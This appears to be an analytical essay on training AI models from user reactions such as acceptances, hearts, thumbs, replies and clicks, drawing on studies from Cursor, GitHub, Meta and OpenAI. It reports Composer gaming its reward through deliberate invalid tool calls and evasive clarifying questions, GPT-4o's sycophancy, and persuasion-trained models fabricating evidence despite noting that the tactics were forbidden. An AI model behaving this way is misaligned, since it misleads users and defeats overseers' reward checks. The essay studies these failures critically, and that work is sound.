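Cursor uses a *policy gradient* method, which makes actions more likely when they have earned a high reward. With θ standing for the model's internal settings and J for its average reward, the direction of the update is

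$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is a suggestion or the choice to show nothing, and R is the reward. The formula requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their responses before updating the model again. Each release and round of data collection takes one and a half to two hours.

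The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. This implies almost no change in the number of accepted suggestions, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the 79 that the new model would make in the same situations. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

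Cursor wanted fewer interruptions, and that is a real benefit. But the 28% figure isn't evidence that the code improved, and Cursor doesn't report whether the accepted suggestions were longer, more correct or more likely to stay in the codebase.

GitHub's results for another Copilot feature follow a similar pattern. *Next edit suggestions* propose changes to existing code. GitHub compared each major update in 2025 with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes.

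| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which users hide suggestions | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The November update raised the acceptance rate the most, but people probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before. The April update had the smallest rise in acceptance rate and by far the largest gain in accepted suggestions. Users complained about too many suggestions after the April release, so more acceptances weren't clearly better either.

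For this feature, GitHub used a large reasoning model to provide the reward by grading suggestions against written criteria, including whether the proposed change was easy to read on screen. The company updated the criteria as it found new kinds of unhelpful edit. It used acceptance only to compare finished models in live tests.

### Composer and the reward for doing nothing

Cursor has since applied live training to Composer, an agentic model that edits files and runs commands at the user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests that it hasn't got worse, and releases it.

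In live comparisons, this training made Composer 1.5's edits persist in users' code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut response times by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error. Faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures Cursor uses when it tests changes to the software around its models. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the agent succeeded. Moving on to another feature suggests that it did, and pasting in an error report suggests that it didn't. The second measure can also cover good explanations that contain no code, which Keep Rate can't.

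Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved *tool calls*, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor used to discard any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

The other problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so a response with no edit couldn't be penalized for bad code. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

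A reward for copies would probably discourage questions instead. The direction depends on how the reward scores failure and inaction. Suppose a successful action earns a, a failed one costs b, and a response without any action earns c. If the chance of success is p, acting pays when

$$p\,a-(1-p)\,b>c,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{b+c}{a+b}$$

The table applies this to Cursor Tab's example and three invented rewards.

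| Reward | Success | Failure | No action | Acting pays when the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Cursor Tab's example | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| Heavy penalty for failed edits | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| The same penalty, with a cost for doing nothing | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

If the reward counts only copied code, a model loses nothing by offering code that will probably fail, so it maximizes its reward by always including something to copy. If failed edits are penalized heavily enough, the model does better by asking a question, even when it has a 70% chance of getting the edit right. Neither reward depends on whether the question would help the user.

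Cursor hasn't published the numbers it used for Composer, so the table can't reproduce what happened. But the episode shows that rewarding use doesn't always produce too much code. It also shows that asking more questions doesn't necessarily mean more candour, since Composer's questions had become a way to avoid penalties.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and calculates rewards, but argue that the model is less likely to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack becomes a bug report that helps the company improve its training.

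Tests can also be poor rewards, which gives the comparison with simulations some support. Cursor trained the later Composer 2.5 on many artificial tasks, such as rebuilding a deleted feature until the software passed its tests again. It reports that creating such tasks at scale led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more capable.

Composer's own failures are weaker support. Cursor reports that it found the fall in editing through monitoring, and that engineers then had to change the reward. Users' reactions had not corrected the behaviour through training. In the same post, Cursor reasons that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition is the point in dispute.

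Users also can't object to faults they don't notice. A security flaw may go unnoticed for months, but Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user checks on them, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since people would be judging finished work.

### Whether accepted and surviving code is good code

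Acceptance does seem to carry some information about quality. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Cursor's data show higher acceptance rates for more expensive models, which are generally more capable. However, Cursor has an interest in how its own cheaper model compares.

Security is harder for users to judge. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, describes BaxBench, a benchmark in which researchers attack programs written by language models. The attacks succeeded on about half the programs that worked correctly. In SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents, most working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

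The review also cites an older experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A programmer with that false belief would accept the code, see it work and keep it, so signals based on acceptance, persistence and the user's next message would all reward an insecure program.

Some problems appear only across a whole project. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, summarise *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), which examined 807 projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but the increases in code complexity and in warnings from automated checks lasted. The study measured the effect of using Cursor, so it can't show whether training on user behaviour contributed to these changes.

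Xia and Miller tracked code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. By the end, 75.8% of the lines written by coding agents were untouched, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines. The agents' lines were newer on average, and after allowing for time, project and file type, the researchers found no significant difference in how quickly people or agents changed them.

The reasons for the changes did differ. Agents' lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, than human lines, with a margin of error from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. A security scanner also gave 1.51 times as many serious warnings per line for agents' code. On these figures, a persistence reward would score agents' code about as highly as human code, even though it needed more repairs.

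Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, question part of this. They applied the methods of five published studies to one collection of 215 projects. Using Xia and Miller's method, they too found no significant difference in survival between agents' code and human code in the same project. But the result about corrective changes depended on how software identified bug fixes.

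Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller had used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and reported agreement of 0.94 on a sample of 100 changes. The poor performance of simple rules makes the extra bug fixes uncertain. This criticism doesn't affect the security warnings, which came from a separate scan.

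Survival also depends on where code is and who looks at it. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of 215 open-source projects, found that a file's size and recent history predicted changes to agents' code better than the code's content did. Code in a file that nobody opens will persist however bad it is. A reward based on persistence would therefore have a version of the propensity problem too, favouring edits in quiet parts of a program over equally good edits in files that people are still working on.

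## Chat models trained on reactions and continued conversation

Chat products log signals that a code editor doesn't, such as hearts, thumbs and whether the user sends another message. Developers have trained chatbots on several of these and reported what changed. Their results bear on two of the argument's premises: that a reward model learns what people act on, and that training then shifts the policy towards it. None of these signals records a user copying a response, so the results apply to copying only by analogy.

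### Predicting hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, leave a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Han and colleagues chose this rare signal because it is clearly positive and the product is large enough to provide plenty of examples.

Users who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day were also more likely to be active in the second week. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The comparison controlled for first-day usage. Even so, people who liked the product from the start would probably both leave hearts and return, so hearts may be weak evidence of which answers brought them back.

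The team trained a small language model to predict whether a response would get a heart, based on the response and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They used a million training examples, with a much higher share of hearts than in real traffic so that the model had enough to learn from. Given one response with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

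Some of that success may come from features of the conversation rather than the quality of the answer. Users left hearts more often in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and often as they said goodbye. A reward model could therefore do well by detecting that a chat was friendly and nearly over.

Han and colleagues considered the related problem that a user reacts to a single response and never compares two answers to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of paired answers, threw away one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on full pairs. But the test left out a difficulty of real traffic, where the prompt gives clues to the label. In the test it gave none, because each prompt was equally likely to keep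 its good answer or its bad one.

The reward model was nevertheless very good at predicting hearts. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. The reward model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tried that version on users. This strongly supports the second premise.

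The reward model was a much worse guide to quality. It gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely leave hearts on refusals. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team used a separate safety reward to offset the problem. People did leave hearts on factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, though Han and colleagues give no figure for this. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

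### More hearts and more goodbyes

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward based on annotators' choices, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on hearts. During training, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one a reward model scored highest, subject to a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

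| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

These results support the third premise, since users left more hearts as the weight on hearts increased. The absolute change was small, as a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. For the version with the lower weight, the margin of error runs from an increase of less than 1% to about 19%.

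The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those figures come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users, and the percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. By the formula given earlier, a gap of 0.25 means that the version without hearts would win about 56% of comparisons with the strongest heart-trained version, and a gap of 0.07 corresponds to a win rate of about 52%.

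Han and colleagues found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so the drop in helpfulness doesn't show that people love unhelpful answers. They attribute it to a limited training budget, since training more towards one goal leaves less for the others. Safety fits the worry slightly better, because hearts and safety tended to conflict. But safety violations rose by just over one percentage point with either weight on hearts, so tripling the weight didn't increase them further.

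The most visible change in the heart-trained versions was their tone, which was more cheerful and included more exclamation marks. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Response length hardly changed, growing by 1% with the lower weight and shrinking by 2% with the higher one. The team had guarded against a change in length by checking beforehand that the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with it. A developer who skipped that check might get a different result.

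The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. In one exchange, the user repeatedly typed gibberish and the strongest version said goodbye each time. In another, the user greeted the assistant and a heart-trained version replied that it had been nice chatting. The researchers saw repeated goodbyes only in the strongest version, but the share of responses containing "bye" almost tripled even at the lower weight.

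The reward model correctly predicted that users would leave more hearts, so better predictions would not have prevented this. The mistake, as in the spreadsheet example, was treating that prediction as a measure of approval.

Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their responses. Many of the dropped questions were probably formulas such as "How can I help you further?", which few people would miss. One of the paper's examples is more relevant to the concern about actionable answers. A user said their day was going badly, and the original version ended its reply by asking what was on the user's mind. The higher-scoring version dropped that question and offered a list of resources. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a large difference in score, and they did not count how often a list or a link replaced a question.

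### Rewarding another message

People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, so rewarding a model when people keep talking might have the opposite effect to rewarding it for hearts. The 2023 study *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* compared several such signals on BlenderBot, a small chatbot with about three billion parameters that people used online in 2022 and early 2023.

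The researchers used 3.1 million of its messages to train a separate classifier for each signal. One predicted whether the user would reply at all, another whether the reply would have at least 20 words, and another whether it would sound joyful and have at least five words. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible responses and a classifier chose one, which is the best-of-n selection described earlier.

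Crowd workers compared the chosen responses with those of the original chatbot, and GPT-3.5 checked the responses for several properties.

| Signal used to choose | New response preferred | Original preferred | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | 32.0% | 33.0% | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
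| Long reply | 43.0% | 31.0% | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joyful reply | 36.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing responses likely to get any reply produced the most controversial remarks, and crowd workers liked the responses no better than the original ones. The researchers suggest that the chatbot was provoking people into answering. Choosing responses likely to get joyful replies halved the share of controversial remarks, and crowd workers preferred those responses. But the researchers point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger at an injustice.

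All three signals were associated with more requests for information, whereas training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions. The contrast makes sense, since a question invites a reply but gives people little reason to react with a heart. It is weaker than it looks, though, because much of the increase in requests may come from choosing among 20 candidates, whatever the signal. When the researchers ignored user behaviour and chose the chatbot's most probable response, 43% of responses asked for information.

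The other differences are uncertain too. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 responses per signal. With so few responses, the rise in controversial remarks from 17% to 24.5% could be chance.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

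Besides the reward based on thumbs, the update included changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It suspected thumbs data in particular because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

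Other accounts put more of the blame on feedback. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. None of these accounts compares the model with one trained the same way but without the thumbs reward. Meta's experiment with hearts did make that kind of comparison, so it is better evidence that a reward based on user reactions can change a chatbot.

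The sycophancy also began before the April update, so the new thumbs reward can't have started it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and those included the March version that the company had just restored.

GPT-4o's sycophancy may also have come from the answer comparisons OpenAI trained it on. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. These choices were explicit feedback, like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If they helped make the model sycophantic, the problem is not limited to signals that a product records without asking users.

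The episode is more informative about how a company can miss such a change. The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

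Four employees told the two reporters that people in the trial preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. This counts against the proposal, mentioned earlier, to use people's later return as evidence of what they want on reflection, because more people returned to the version that flattered them. A longer trial might have shown people tiring of the praise, as many did in public within two days. But the people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, and may not have been typical of those in the trial.

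### OpenAI's aims after the update

OpenAI responded immediately by promising to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. In August 2025, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured lasting usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product has worked, and it introduced break reminders for long sessions.

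In the same post, OpenAI says that if a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the arguments, but leave the decision to the user. A direct instruction would be easier to act on, so any reward for immediate action would work against this behaviour.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to care how often people use ChatGPT. It wrote in its August post that people who find the product helpful will want to subscribe for the long term. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

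In December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman had asked staff for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean more engagement even at the cost of more sycophancy. The quoted words are too vague to support that reading because they don't specify which signals he meant or how staff should use them. A company can track daily users, or even set targets for them, without using them as a reward in training. OpenAI's statement that it cares less about time spent than about users' success describes how it judges the product, but doesn't specify which signals it trains on.

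In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o the following month. To Vima reports that officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, many of them against the decision, and one man credited the model with talking him out of suicide. Other users and their families sued OpenAI over suicides and mental breakdowns. The model's readiness to affirm what users felt, which some people valued most, appears to have harmed others, and an average of users' reactions would conceal that difference.

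### Character chatbots built for engagement

Engagement is the stated goal of Meta's character chatbots, whereas OpenAI says it is not the goal of ChatGPT. People create characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues measured *breadth*, which is how regularly people used the chatbots, and *depth*, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch increased both measures in week-long trials. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

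Despite this goal, the team made little direct use of user behaviour as a reward. It trained its main reward model on annotators' comparisons of how engaging responses were. It also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, leave a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. It used only the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate, and decided against using any of the predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

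According to the paper, users often ignored an early clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward model came to favour long answers over questions. People also tended to react at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, and this taught Meta AI to say goodbye.

The other two reasons concern the conversation around the response. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the use. It could also pick up the user's mood from earlier turns instead of judging the latest response. Both are real cases of the confusion between prompt and answer that could affect a reward for copies.

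The finding about clarifying questions comes closest to the original worry. The question made the later answer possible but received no credit for it. Rewarding copying would probably have the same effect, because a user who answers a question about their database and then receives the right script will copy the script, not the question. Nie and colleagues don't report how strong the preference for long answers was, and they observed it in a product for entertainment and companionship, where clarifying questions may matter less than they do at work.

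The twelfth version of the character chatbot scored well on one reward model but disappointed users. This failure differed from Meta AI's goodbyes because the heart model correctly predicted what users would do, while the chatbot's reward model, trained on user traffic, did not. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated the new version above the old one in just 43.7% of comparisons. The disagreement could have warned the team that the first model's scores had become unreliable, and Meta now monitors such gaps.

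Emojis also surged around this time, and Nie and colleagues changed their annotator instructions and training data to reduce them. The surge can't fully explain the failure, because it began with the eleventh version, which increased depth by 18.2%. It is also unclear how far user behaviour was responsible. The paper cites the twelfth version as a reason not to train directly on behavioural signals, which implies that this version was trained that way, but it doesn't describe how.

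The seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta built it on. On one programming test it scored 66.6%, compared with Llama's 86.0%. Reactions from the public can't have caused the decline, because Meta trained the seventh version before the public launch. Training a model for short, sociable conversation may be enough to weaken its maths.

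### Why lists hardly increased

Over the 15 versions of the character chatbots, the share of responses with a list changed by 13.7% relative to its starting value, while the share with emojis changed by 238.5%. Average length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens. These results count against the simplest version of the worry, that any reward based on user behaviour makes a chatbot use more lists and other tidy formats.

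It is weak evidence, partly because a 60-token reply from a fictional character has little room for a list. The team also tried to control such features by discarding comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, and by checking whether particular formats were more common among the winners. These precautions could have limited lists too, although emojis still rose sharply despite being tracked.

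A format can also spread when the reward doesn't favour it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to language models' tendency to imitate earlier turns in a conversation. If an assistant used more code blocks after training with a copy reward, a developer would need to compare it with one trained on the same conversations without that reward before blaming the reward.

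Lists may have changed little simply because they had no special connection with the signals in use. People left hearts when a chat ended warmly, and the chatbot became warmer and quicker to end chats. Users gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, and GPT-4o probably became more agreeable partly as a result. BlenderBot's users replied to provocative remarks, so selecting for replies seems to have made such remarks more common.

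In each case, the chatbot produced more of whatever tended to accompany the signal. Judging by Stack Overflow's logs, copying tends to accompany code, so training on copies would be more likely than training on heart reactions to fill answers with code blocks and ready-made text, and less likely to make them cheerful.

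## Ads, headlines and posts written to win clicks

Some developers now train language models to write ads, headlines and posts that win clicks. A text can attract more clicks by being clearer or more appealing while staying just as true, or by promising something false. Both raise the click count, so a developer has to check the text to know which has happened.

### Meta's ad writer

Advertisers on Facebook can have a language model rewrite their text, then choose up to five versions to run. Meta trained its first models for this to imitate curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, to write ads that people click.

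The reward came from old ads. Many advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience, so only the text differed. The team turned these trials into about seven million pairs, labelled the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on them. This avoids much of the propensity problem, because both texts in a pair were shown to similar readers and aimed at the same action.

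The reward model picked the winner of a new pair of texts only about 57% of the time, probably in part because the labels were noisy. Meta included texts with as few as 2,000 views. At a click rate of 3%, that is 60 clicks, so two equally good texts could easily differ by ten clicks.

Training against this reward model reliably raised the score, but after enough steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. They also tended to get longer, so the team penalized length. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human ratings to choose a version from before the decline.

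The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, though the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Meta takes this as a sign that they liked the suggestions, but the additional variations could account for some of the extra clicks, because Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best.

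The test is good evidence that training on clicks increases clicks, but the paper reports no measure of accuracy. It also doesn't report purchases, which Meta considered too rare to train on. A misleading ad should raise clicks more than purchases, so comparing the two could have helped show whether the ads were misleading. Advertisers provide some protection because they approve every text and know their own products, but they can also profit from exaggeration.

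### Simulated customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) checked for misleading content, though their audience was simulated. They trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

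The model wrote competing versions of each item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters from a dataset of short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character commented on the versions and chose one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice and discarded the rest. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

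For each task, GPT-4o then checked texts covering 1,024 new items for several kinds of problem. The table shows the results of text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement on the original model.

| Task | Problem | Model | Win rate | Texts with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
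| Elections | Figures not in the source | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Figures not in the source | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist language | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Populist language | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Figures not in the source | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Figures not in the source | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
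| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten rows, but most of the changes are small. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those numbers come from different training methods, and the method behind the 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise is from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. By a rough calculation, the only change clearly too large to be chance is the rise in unsupported figures in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's fall on the same measure is borderline.

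El and Zou call the unsupported figures disinformation. In one example, a post about a bombing in Pakistan put the death toll at 80, while the article reported at least 78 deaths. But the check detected only numbers missing from the source, so it would miss false claims that contained no numbers and flag true figures taken from elsewhere. The check for populism detected phrases such as "take back", which need not be false.

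Deception can't explain much of the models' success unless the checks missed most of it. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's posts, the same calculation gives at most about two-fifths. Most of the improvement came from texts that were more attractive and, as far as GPT-4o could tell, no less true.

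Some of the results depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, populist language and misrepresentation still rose, by an average of 19% and 18% respectively. Unsupported figures in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

### Simulated readers and real ones

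El and Zou repeated the comparison with people for sales pitches, but not for speeches or posts. They showed 38 online participants pitches for 49 products, and the participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. The researchers treated these choices as independent, even though each person made many of them. The experiment confirms that the pitches became more appealing, but El and Zou didn't test whether people preferred the misleading ones.

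A direct comparison with real clicks is less favourable to simulation. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed its visitors competing headlines for the same article. When the researchers asked an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model which of two headlines it would click, it picked the real winner 53.7% of the time. Anthropic's much stronger Opus 5.5 managed 72.1%. After training on past clicks, the same Qwen model reached 86.5%. (The researchers chose pairs with a clear winner, which partly explains why this is so much higher than the figure for Meta's reward model.)

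Before that training, Qwen favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks from real readers. A headline writer trained on Qwen's preferences would therefore have learned to write headlines that put readers off. Jung and An also cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that models often predict the direction of an effect correctly but are much less reliable about its size. Simulated audiences can therefore show which tactics a model picks up from a particular judge, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much more misleading a model would become if it learned from the public.

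El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they know things that aren't in the text, but that protection seems unreliable. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models that were allowed to lie argue with people for or against conspiracy theories. The models shifted average belief substantially in both directions, and people rated the ones arguing for a conspiracy as more informative and collaborative. However, arguments against conspiracies more often produced large changes of mind, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false ones.

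### When persuasion is the only goal

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger rise in fabrication than El and Zou did. They had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were easy to identify. Another language model played the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was how much the prosecutor's three messages raised the juror's stated probability of convicting.

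With a juror who started at 10%, training the smaller model increased the average shift from 49 percentage points to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward didn't distinguish them from lying.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar result for bargaining. Training a model to maximise its own payoff made it more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and the training included a KL penalty.

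Wei and colleagues tried describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt and training the model on honest examples beforehand. Both helped at first, but the effects faded as the model learned from the juror. In some cases, the model noted in its written reasoning which tactics were off limits but still used them in its argument. Additional training in spotting fabrications made the models almost perfect at that task but hardly changed how they argued.

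Penalising the tactics directly worked better. The reward became

$$r=(\mu_3-\mu_0)+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k$$

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probabilities before the first message and after the third, r_f is the formatting bonus, and x_k is 1 if forbidden tactic k appears anywhere in the trial. This cut the average number of forbidden tactics by more than half. It also made the models less persuasive. The smaller model's average shift grew by 27%, compared with about three-quarters in the original experiment.

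Under this formula, a first fabrication increases the reward only if it raises the juror's probability by more than 30 points. Further fabrications add no penalty because x_k is already 1. That may be one reason the penalty reduced coercive tactics more than dishonest ones, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Headline writers trained on real clicks

Upworthy's records are the main public source for training headline writers on real clicks. According to *LOLA* (2024), the average test compared four or five versions, and each version got about 54 clicks from 3,569 views. Visitors saw only the headline, sometimes with a picture, before clicking, so their clicks don't show whether the article matched the headline.

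The data are also biased towards clickbait. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) describes them as a clickbait dataset by definition, since Upworthy was optimising for clicks and helped create the style. A model could learn this style by imitating Upworthy's headlines, even without a reward for clicks.

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) deliberately set out to generate sensational headlines. They trained a scorer to recognise headlines that attracted many comments and used its score as a reward. Maximising the score produced unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines. They fixed this by balancing the reward against ordinary training on example headlines, after which human judges considered 60.8% of the results sensational. The unnatural phrases were the same kind of failure as AdLlama's repetitive ads, which is easier to notice than a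 fluent headline that misleads people.

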